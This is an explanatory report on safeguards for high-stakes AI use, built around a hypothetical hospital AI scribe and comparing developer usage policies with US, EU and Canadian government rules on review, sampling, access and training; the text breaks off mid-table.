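# Access controls, narrow task scoping, output sampling and staff training as safeguards for high-stakes AI use

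## What are these safeguards, and which uses are they for?

Access controls, narrow task scoping, output sampling and staff training are safeguards for organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) where a mistake can harm someone's health or make them lose money, their job or their legal rights. The organisation restricts who can use the system and what the system can access, limits the tasks it gives the system, checks a portion of the results, and teaches staff how to work with the system. All four safeguards are older than AI. Banks restrict who can move money, and factories have inspected samples of their output for about a century. Applying these safeguards to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write in response to instructions, became common advice after 2020, when OpenAI began to sell access to its models.

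A use of AI is high-stakes when an error can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights, money, work or access to services. Even routine clerical work can meet that test. If a doctor prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug and the model drafting the visit note writes 50, the next doctor may rely on the wrong dose. In a benefits office, a model that summarises applications might count a one-off payment as monthly income, and a caseworker who relies on the summary might then turn down a family that qualifies. A model that drafts police reports from body-camera audio might attribute a bystander's words to the suspect, and a prosecutor may later read that sentence as the officer's own recollection.

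Developers define high-stakes use slightly differently. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) refer to steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers similar uses, including medication doses and eligibility for public benefits, but exempts internal drafting and summarising that is not itself the final recommendation. A visit note could well fall under that exemption, but a wrong dose in it can still reach the patient, so a hospital would be unwise to simply adopt a supplier's definition.

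### The parties, and a hospital as an example

The developer is the company that makes the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, a benefits agency or a police force. Often another company builds a product on the developer's model and supplies it to the deployer. The staff user is the person in the deployer's organisation who works with the system and acts on its outputs. Some documents call this person the operator, a word that others use for the deployer. The person affected is the patient, claimant or suspect, who suffers the consequences of an error and may never learn that AI wrote the first draft.

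A hypothetical hospital can illustrate these safeguards. Its clinicians produce 10,000 visit notes a month. A language model drafts each note from a transcript of the consultation. The clinician who saw the patient reads, corrects and signs the draft, and the signed note goes into the patient's record. Real products of this kind are called AI scribes.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute every important error it reported. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication, and some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have happened. At that rate, about 3,130 of the invented hospital's 10,000 monthly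 drafts would contain an error.

That figure comes from scribes that had no access to a patient record. Without the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented, the rate falls to 24.8%. The consultations were recordings and scripted scenarios, with no live patients. The larger problem is deciding what counts as an error. In a sample of the same notes, Fox and colleagues found that the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. The errors in the strict count appear to be real, since a clinician with no part in the study upheld all 12 that he or she examined. But a physician on the study team also reviewed nine candidates that the panel had rejected, and judged every one a genuine failure. So the error rate, meaning the share of outputs that contain an error of the kind being counted, can't be calculated until someone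 writes down what that kind is.

AI scribes for health services appear to make the same sorts of mistake. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) describes tests in which companies ran two simulated consultations through their scribes. Of the 20 systems the province approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

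### The four safeguards

An access control is a rule, enforced by software or procedure, about who may use a system or what the system may reach. It is meant to prevent use by the wrong person. In the hospital, a clinician might have to log in before requesting a draft, and could open drafts only for their own patients. The scribe would have permission to read one transcript and write one draft, but not to search the whole archive. Security engineers call this least privilege: each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. As an example of what can happen without such limits, the Auditor General of Ontario reports that in September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool, which a former staff member had used, recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Access controls do not, however, prevent a properly logged-in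 doctor from receiving a draft with the wrong drug in it.

The task scope is the set of tasks, inputs and outputs for which the deployer has approved the system. Narrowing it guards against uses that nobody has tested. Suppose the hospital tested the scribe on adult outpatient visits in English and was satisfied with the results. A ward then starts to use it for children, whose doses depend on weight, or for consultations through an interpreter. The earlier tests provide no evidence that the scribe works in either case. Staff can check a written scope to see which uses have been tested, and software can enforce it, for example by offering the scribe only in the approved clinics. The US standards institute NIST likewise suggests that an organisation's AI risk policies define the scope of a system's purposes and intended uses.

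Output sampling means checking a selection of outputs, usually after use, to estimate the quality of the whole. It is meant to catch declines in quality that would otherwise go unnoticed. Performance can change, or "drift", because the supplier replaces the model, the patients change, or a clinic buys worse microphones. A single clinician would struggle to notice drift. If errors rise from two notes in a hundred to four, someone who signs twenty notes a day sees one more bad note every two or three days, which is easy to mistake for chance. The hospital also cannot count on the supplier to warn it. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they audited, so a buyer might have no way of knowing that a product had changed.

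Staff training teaches the people who work with the system what it does, which mistakes to expect from it and when not to use it. It is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have raised doubt. For example, a clinician who knows that AI scribes sometimes invent physical examinations has a reason to check that part of the note after a telephone call with a patient. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to set proficiency standards for users and to train them to detect errors. Uptake can be poor when a course is optional. The Auditor General of Ontario reported that by August 2025, 1,800 of the province's 55,000 public servants, or about 3%, had completed the province's course on responsible use of AI.

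### Checking every output, and checking some of them

People often use "human review" for two different activities. In before-use review, a qualified person checks every output before anyone relies on it, to stop individual errors. The clinician's signature in the invented hospital is meant to be this kind of review. Output sampling measures quality. If the hospital's quality team reads 200 of last month's 10,000 notes, any wrong dose in the other 9,800 stays there. How much the team learns about the month as a whole depends on the size of the sample and how rare the errors are.

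Neither activity can replace the other. If 3,130 of a hospital's 10,000 monthly drafts contain one error each, and clinicians notice 80% of errors (their reviewer sensitivity), they correct 2,504 drafts and sign 626 that are still wrong. If the wards are busier the next month and sensitivity drops to 60%, the same number of faulty drafts leaves 1,252 faulty notes in the record, twice as many. The paperwork shows 10,000 drafts and 10,000 signatures in both months, so someone has to go back and check the signed notes to find the errors that clinicians missed.

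The stage at which the hospital samples notes also matters. Drafts sampled before clinicians review them show how well the model performs, while signed notes show how well the model and clinicians perform together, which is closer to what patients experience. By sampling both, the hospital can estimate how much clinician review improves the notes.

Deployers do not always require users to confirm that they have reviewed AI output. The Auditor General of Ontario found that guidelines told doctors to review their notes, but AI scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had done so. The auditors recommended requiring this confirmation, which would be an improvement, though it would not prove that a doctor had reviewed the notes. The UK government's toolkit classifies user checks of AI-generated content as "transference", which moves responsibility to someone else, and staff training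 as "limitation", which keeps the risk itself within bounds.

### Where the advice appears

Deployers get much of this advice from the documentation of the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users register and log in, and that the application send OpenAI a scrambled identifier for each user, so that the company can trace abuse to an individual without learning a name. It also recommends narrowing inputs and outputs, since a menu of fixed choices is safer than an open text box, and fetching an existing help article can be safer than writing a new answer. Wherever possible, and above all in high-stakes fields, it recommends that people review outputs before they are used. Those reviewers should know the system's limitations and have access to the source material, such as the original notes when they check a summary. The invented hospital would therefore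 have to show the transcript next to the draft, because a clinician with only the draft could check it only from memory.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for companies that connect their software to its model Claude, overlaps with this but has another purpose. It suggests user IDs, account sign-up, restricting users to a limited set of prompts or a fixed body of documents, and an internal human review system. The reviewers look at prompts that an automated filter has marked as harmful, so that the company can restrict or remove repeat offenders. They do not check whether answers are correct, so a hospital could follow the whole page without learning how many of its notes name the wrong drug.

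The conditions for using OpenAI's models on Databricks, a data platform that resells access to them, also emphasise misuse. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* demand that chat applications stay on a topic, that deployers authenticate or log users from outside the organisation, and that a human review any generated code before it goes into production. Here "high risk" covers any application with a chat window, so it includes uses with much lower stakes than setting a medication dose. Google's documents come closer to addressing honest mistakes. Its *Safety guidance* for the Gemini models observes that narrower tasks, or tasks under closer human oversight, often carry less risk, and gives the example of a tool that expands an outline rather than writing a whole email. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* documentation calls for "meaningful human supervision" where outputs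 could materially affect individual rights.

Regular sampling for accuracy is the weakest part of this guidance. OpenAI advises testing on a wide range of inputs and giving users a way to report problems, and Google advises a monitored feedback channel. Both feedback channels depend on someone noticing the error first. Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to recommending regular sampling. It suggests that customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock store prompts and answers for their own evaluation. The UK government goes further and asks for regular monitoring against defined limits, with an alert when live performance departs from earlier test results.

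For a time, OpenAI did some of the deployer's checking. When it opened its API in 2020, every application had to pass a production review before going live. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how open-ended it was. They worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and the remedies they listed included a human in the loop, access restrictions, topic limits and active monitoring. The review form asked developers to describe such measures and supply a video of the application at work, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A reply on OpenAI's forum put the threshold for review at more than five people receiving the outputs, colleagues included.

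OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a cap on output length, which the company introduced because it feared long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. Actual misuse included spam for dubious medical products, which needs only a few lines.

In June 2022 three sellers of language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint principles, with supporting statements from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers name the domains that need extra scrutiny, document known weaknesses and safety practices for particular uses, and enforce their rules, possibly by approving applications in advance. On 25 October OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register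 applications and monitored for violations instead. A hospital that built a scribe on an OpenAI model after that could no longer expect the company to examine its plan before launch, and had to decide for itself who should use the scribe and for what.

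## What do AI companies and governments require?

A hospital that builds an AI scribe on a commercial model must follow the developer's usage policy, and the developer can suspend a customer that breaks it. Government rules may also apply, depending on where the hospital is and who runs it. A US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, for instance, must follow directives from the White House budget office, while a German hospital comes under the EU's AI Act. Nearly all of these rules require some human oversight. They differ on whether a person must look at every output, and they contain very little about checking a sample.

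### Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses

Anthropic introduced special requirements for high-risk uses in 2024. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that customers were using Claude to help with decisions that required specialist knowledge and could have serious consequences for individuals. The version that took effect on 6 June 2024 named seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. In these areas, a qualified professional in the field had to review content for consumers or the general public before it was released, and decisions about an individual before they became final. Anthropic strongly encouraged review for everything else but did not require it. Customers also had to disclose that AI was helping to inform their decisions or recommendations.

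Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August and effective from 15 September, narrowed the requirements to cases where a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", excluding dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it left some cases unclear. If an employer uses Claude to rank job applicants and only the recruiter sees the ranking, the 2024 text plainly covered that use because it involves a decision about an individual. It is much less clear whether the ranking is consumer-facing, even though an applicant could be rejected because of a mistake in it.

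The current text resolves that case. Anthropic announced it on 8 October 2026, and the policy page on Anthropic's own site gives 12 November 2026 as the date it took effect. There are now eleven areas:

- legal advice
- medicine
- finance
- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to healthcare
- public benefits and services
- legal status and the adjudication of disputes

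*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that journalism is no longer on the list. Each area covers specific acts. Employment includes screening candidates, setting shifts and evaluating a worker's performance. Medicine includes diagnosis, changing a dose and interpreting a person's test results to advise on treatment. A qualified person must review a recommendation on such acts before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision, as with the recruiter's ranking.

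Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed and that the policy only clarifies when they apply. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) similarly describes most of the changes as clarifications. That seems to understate the change to disclosure. The earlier wording, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), required disclosure when a customer presented outputs directly to individuals. The new wording also covers anyone who is the subject of a decision. A landlord who turns down a tenant based on Claude's ranking now has to tell the tenant that AI was involved, even if the tenant never saw the ranking.

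The policy's description of the reviewer has also changed from the 2024 wording, "qualified professional in that field". The reviewer must now have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. They must also have the authority to change the recommendation, and they remain responsible for what the organisation delivers or decides. The authority requirement is an improvement. In many offices a junior caseworker can read a proposed refusal but needs a supervisor's permission to overturn it, so review by that caseworker alone would not satisfy the policy.

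The review must also be "meaningful", which Anthropic does not define. The policy sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to have the source material. At three minutes a note, the invented hospital's clinicians would spend 500 hours a month reviewing 10,000 notes. Without a minimum, an administrator trying to save money would be tempted to count a one-minute review as meaningful.

Where the law allows it, a customer may act on Claude's recommendation without human review in four cases: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. The result must be wholly favourable to the person, so a partial approval or a reduced amount does not qualify.

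There is a good case for this waiver. A wrongly refused benefit can leave a family without money for rent, and reviewing approvals delays payments to people entitled to them. But a wrong approval can also hurt people, because an agency that discovers an overpayment may ask for the money back after the family has spent it. If a benefits office processes 1,000 applications and the model would approve 700 and refuse 300, caseworkers using the waiver review only the 300 refusals. If 5% of the approvals are wrong, 35 mistaken grants go through unreviewed, and the caseworkers' corrections don't show how common such mistakes are. An office that uses the waiver therefore needs output sampling more than one that reviews everything, but the policy does not mention it.

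The hypothetical hospital may be exempt from these requirements because internal drafting is one of several exempt supporting tasks. If the scribe began proposing new doses for the patient, it would be making a medical recommendation of the kind on the list. If the hospital connected Claude to an infusion pump that acted without human approval, further rules for physical equipment would apply. A qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time, and the pump or a separate controller would have to enforce the maximum dose independently of the model.

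Rijo also noticed that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas previously it had to learn of one. This gives the company more discretion but probably does little to enforce the review requirement, because the prompts and answers that pass between a hospital and Anthropic don't show whether a doctor read the answer before signing.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. They prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI lists twelve such areas, most of which are also on Anthropic's list of eleven, which treats migration as part of legal status. OpenAI adds critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and national security and policing.

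Until this revision, the prohibition covered high-stakes "decisions", as a copy of OpenAI's policies from November 2025 shows. The new text refers to "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. The change suits agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser. An agent that files a benefits claim with the wrong income may well cause the claimant to lose the benefit, even though it has not decided anything about them.

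OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's in that it has no general waiver for favourable outcomes. It is also vaguer, because it does not specify who should carry out the review, what qualifications they need or whether they must be able to change the result. The policy is stricter for tools that give people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, where a licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement". That could mean a doctor reading each answer, or perhaps one who helped to design the tool and checks it occasionally. The high-stakes rule also does not require anyone to tell the person affected that AI played a part.

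OpenAI stopped requiring ordinary developers to get advance approval in 2022, but it has since reinstated the requirement for some customers. Anyone who wants to use its services for policing, national security or intelligence must first obtain the company's review and approval, as must platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. A police force that wanted to draft reports with an OpenAI model would apparently need permission. Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone, whether or not a human reviews them. That prohibition might not cover a tool that only drafts reports, but it would cover a draft that recommended charges.

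### The US government's seven practices

US federal agencies have their own rules for AI, whichever developer they buy from. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. Much of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for what it calls high-impact AI.

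AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, jobs and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets. The memorandum also lists fifteen groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and treatment, identifying criminal suspects, and deciding on federal benefits. An official who thinks that a listed use does not meet the definition must give the reasons in writing. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a use from the category, even if an employee approves each result.

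A lot depends on the words "principal basis". A model that summarises a benefits application might count if the caseworker decides from the summary and rarely opens the file, but it probably doesn't if the caseworker reads the whole file and glances at the summary afterwards. The classification therefore depends on staff habits, which an official filling in a form may not know.

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

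1. Test the system before deployment. An agency without access to the model itself can send it queries and examine the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment, covering the intended purpose, the quality of the data, the likely effects and the costs. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment.
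4. Train and assess the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, and take it into account.

The third practice comes closest to output sampling. Agencies must conduct "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible", and their monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting (drift). But the human review is of the use case, not specifically its outputs, so an agency could do it by reading 500 outputs or by holding a meeting. Vought sets no frequency or sample size, and agencies can skip testing and review where they aren't feasible.

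The memorandum is more exact about training than either company's policy. Training must be periodic and "specific to the AI system or service being operated", as well as to the way staff use it, so a general online course on responsible AI would not be enough. A federal hospital with an AI scribe would have to teach clinicians about that scribe, and presumably about the kinds of mistake it makes. The agency decides how often to repeat the training.

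The memorandum covers task scope in the impact assessment, where the agency must record the system's intended purpose. The agency must also reassess the system after a significant modification, such as a major change in the context or purpose of its use. Extending a scribe from adults to children would arguably require a new assessment. The seven practices do not include access controls, which are required by the general federal rules on information security that still apply to AI systems.

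Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. People who interact with the AI in a pilot should be able to opt in and out when possible, and agencies should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. Vought does not define "limited", so a pilot could run for six weeks in one clinic or a year in ten clinics. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and has to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

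### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the system. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies to find out what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Some agencies appear to have met the deadline. The Department of Labor reported pausing or discontinuing any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help read colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

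A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that its monitoring protocols were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories, and some of the agencies that had not done so did not reply to the reporters. Homeland Security was in a partial government shutdown at the time, though it had known about the deadline for a year. Its agents were also using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

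Agencies removed a few uses from the rules by reclassifying them. In April, the Department of Energy changed two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI-powered records management system. These changes may be right, since an office assistant that helps to write emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But agencies made them just as the high-impact label began to require extra work of them, and an outsider reading the inventory cannot easily tell whether an agency was fixing a mistake or avoiding the rules.

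Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected more waivers later. He also pointed out that the Biden administration had issued broadly similar requirements in March 2024, which gave agencies two years to prepare.

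FedScoop's findings, which come from inventories and spokespeople, show how far agencies had got with the paperwork. Even complete inventories would reveal little about how agencies check outputs. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies answer one multiple-choice question on whether a process for ongoing monitoring exists and another on whether they have established sufficient and periodic training. It has no field for how many outputs staff checked or how many errors they found, so an agency that reads ten outputs a year could give the same answer as one that reads ten a day.

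The guidance also lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including transcribing virtual meetings and interviews and writing first drafts of documents. High-impact uses do not qualify. A tool that drafts notes about people is a borderline case, and its classification determines whether the public sees a separate entry for it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Its main duties for deployers, set out in Article 26, concern high-risk systems, which come in two groups. One group covers uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, essential services such as public benefits and credit, policing, and migration. The other is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

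Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a deployer to use a high-risk system according to the instructions of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. This is a form of task scoping. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

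These duties do not require a review of every output. Under Article 14, two people must generally verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, the deployer can decide how closely its overseers check outputs. The logs could be a good basis for output sampling, since a quality team can draw old cases from them at random, but the Act does not require this.

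The 2024 wording of Article 4, on AI literacy, requires providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff who work with it. The measures should reflect the staff's knowledge and experience and the context of use. A scribe that only writes up consultations is probably not high-risk, because note-taking is not on the Annex III list and a plain transcription tool may not be a medical device. A hospital using such a scribe would then have a duty under Article 4 but not under Article 26.

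The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes amendments that Parliament approved to make compliance easier for companies while keeping the law's main provisions. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the main deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second group of high-risk duties follows in August 2028, and a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) also shows the law taking full effect that year. The Act's separate transparency rules, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI, were not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026. A benefits office in the EU that uses AI to assess applications therefore does not have to comply with Article 26 until December 2027.

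The substance of the high-risk duties seems to have survived. Mills reported that the obligations on human oversight, risk management and data governance for the eight Annex III areas are unchanged. This disappointed the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendments would have replaced Article 4's literacy duty on companies with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so a deployer should check the consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording.

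Deployers also have a reason to use a system only for the task they bought it for. Mills (2026) noted in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes a supplier's system for a high-risk use, modifies it substantially or sells it under its own name. If a hospital started using its scribe to rank emergency patients by urgency, an Annex III use, it would become responsible for the design, testing and documentation of a triage system.

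### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, has more finely graded requirements. It covers federal systems that make or recommend administrative decisions about people. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, where a decision's effects are minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and permanent. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

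In the 2019 version, a system at Level I or II can decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Level I requires no training, and Level II requires documentation on how the system works. At Level III, staff must complete training courses. At Level IV, the courses must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff took them. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. Departments must monitor outcomes at every level.

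The American memorandum has a single threshold, so a use is either high-impact and subject to all seven practices, or exempt from them. Under the Canadian scheme, a department that argues its system down a level still has some duties, so disputes over classification should matter less. But the scheme requires a human decision only from Level III up, which gives a department that wants full automation an incentive to have its system rated Level II.

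### Every output or a sample

The table compares these rules with the four safeguards. It lists review before use and output sampling separately because rules that require one often omit the other.

| Rule | Access control | Task scope | Before-use review | Output sampling | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No rule on which staff may use the system | Eleven high-risk areas; decisions in criminal justice prohibited | Every high-risk recommendation, except some wholly favourable ones | No rule | Reviewer must have relevant training or experience |
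| OpenAI, November 2026 | Prior approval for police, national security and intelligence uses | Twelve sensitive areas | Every high-stakes action | No rule | No rule; licensed professional involved in some advice |
| Vought's M-25-21, 2025 | Left to general federal security rules | Purpose recorded; reassessment after significant changes | Suitable oversight, with no rule for each output | Periodic human review where feasible; no sample size | Periodic and specific to the system |
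| EU AI Act, 2024 wording | No specific rule in Article 26 | Use according to the provider's instructions | Remote biometric identification only | Monitoring and logs; no sample required | Trained overseers; AI literacy for staff |
| Canadian directive, 2019 wording | Security risk assessment | New assessment when scope changes | Final human decision at Levels III and IV | Monitoring of outcomes; no sample size | Rises from none to recurring courses |

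Both companies require a person to review each high-stakes result, but neither requires the customer to check how well the reviewers do this. The governments' rules instead require the organisation to monitor the system's performance over time, and mostly reserve individual review for the most serious decisions. A federal agency that uses Claude for a high-impact purpose may have to do both, since Anthropic's policy applies alongside the memorandum unless the agency has negotiated different terms.

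A private American hospital has fewer obligations of this kind. M-25-21 does not bind it, and the drafting exemption may free its scribe from Anthropic's review requirement. Even if the hospital makes clinicians review and sign every note, neither the policy nor the memorandum would require it to later count the errors they missed. A federal hospital would have to conduct periodic reviews, but the memorandum gives no guidance on how many notes to read each month.

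## Who should be allowed to use the system?

Most of these rules let the hospital decide which of its staff may use the scribe. Suppose it decides that only clinicians who have completed its training may generate notes, and only for their own patients. To enforce that, the hospital has to know who is requesting a draft, what that person may do and which patients are theirs. It also has to record each request, and end a person's access when the reason for it ends.

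### Access control in the hospital

The hospital first gives each clinician a personal account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A criminal can still trick a clinician into typing both into a fake login page. Phishing-resistant methods prevent this, for example by using a small security key that works only on the genuine site.

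Next, the hospital assigns each person a role. In role-based access control, permissions belong to the role, and people get them by holding it. A doctor who passes the scribe course becomes a "trained clinician" in the system, and a doctor who hasn't taken the course does not, however senior. If the hospital later wants to remove a function from all 300 trained clinicians, an administrator changes one role instead of 300 accounts. The roles might look like this:

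| Role | Request a draft | Sign a note | Read signed notes | Change who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clinician | Own patients | Own patients | Own patients | No |
| Untrained clinician | No | Own patients, without the scribe | Own patients | No |
| Quality reviewer | No | No | Notes in the sample | No |
| System administrator | No | No | No | Yes, with a manager's approval |

Limiting doctors to their "own patients" requires a further check, because two doctors with the same role have different patients. When a doctor requests a draft, the software can look for the patient on that doctor's appointment or ward list. The list will sometimes be wrong, such as when a doctor covers for a sick colleague. Hospitals often handle such cases with "break-glass" access, which lets the doctor in as soon as they enter a reason, and someone reviews the access afterwards. Without that review,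 doctors could easily use break-glass access to get around the rule.

The software also logs who requested each draft, for which patient and when. If a patient complains that a stranger has seen their record, the log can show who opened it. It can also reveal patterns, such as a clinician requesting drafts while off duty. But a log is only useful if someone reads it, and if it includes transcripts, access to it needs to be limited too.

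Finally, the hospital withdraws access when someone leaves, moves to a job that doesn't involve patients or lets their training lapse. This step is easy to forget, because people who leave have no reason to complain that their accounts still work. The Ontario leak came from a former staff member's transcription tool. If a hospital checks its list of users once a year, a clinician who leaves the day after a check could keep access for almost twelve months. Credentials that expire shorten that period. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals wider use of its models, customers must replace API keys (the long passwords that programs use) at least every seven days, so a forgotten key works for a week at most.

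### How developers trace misuse to one person

A developer may receive all of a hospital's requests through one account, and then it can't tell the clinicians apart unless the hospital labels them. OpenAI recommends labeling each user with a scrambled identifier, which the customer makes by hashing the person's email address or internal user ID and sends with every request from that person. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters, and there is no practical way to run a good one backwards. If OpenAI warns the hospital about one identifier, the hospital can look up whose it is. But anyone with a list of staff email addresses could hash each one and look for a match, so an internal number that outsiders don't know is a better input.

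OpenAI does not require these identifiers, but if a hospital leaves them out, one employee's requests could end every clinician's access to the scribe. OpenAI classifies requests by how dangerous they appear. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model.

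Identifiers let OpenAI act against an individual user. It may delay an answer while it runs more checks, and it blocks a user's identifier when it is highly confident that they have broken its rules. At present it may do this over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI warns that it cannot currently unblock an identifier, and it expects customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If it blocked an infectious-disease specialist by mistake, the hospital would apparently have no approved way to restore that doctor's access. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, even if each one came from a user with an identifier.

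Under its usage policy, Anthropic may similarly warn a user, slow or limit their use, suspend them or terminate their access. The policy forbids anyone to evade a ban through another account or to give a banned person access, so a clinician who lends a login to a banned colleague also breaks the rules.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals, about one for every 28 bans, and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every 31 appeals. The low number of reversals might mean that Anthropic rarely bans people by mistake, but many people may not bother to appeal. The total also includes bans for breaching its consumer terms and its rules on supported countries. It measures how much Anthropic polices its accounts, not how often professional users misuse the model or how many of them it fails to catch.

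### Vetted access to blocked capabilities

Developers also block some requests from everyone except customers they have vetted. They do this mainly for cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. A security team can use instructions for breaking into a hospital's network to help repair it, and a criminal could use the same instructions to steal patient records. The model can't reliably tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

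An AI developer can give vetted users more access than it gives the public. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards pass certain security tasks, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), to a less capable model. Vetted users can do more of this work with Mythos. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and was working with the US government to admit others.

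This kind of vetting began on a smaller scale. In 2025, Anthropic already exempted some users from the classifiers, the programs that screen a model's output, after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, obeyed its policies and kept information secure. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, replaced a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models with three tiers that also include Mythos. The conditions rise with the level of danger:

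| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Security the customer must have | Maximum users |
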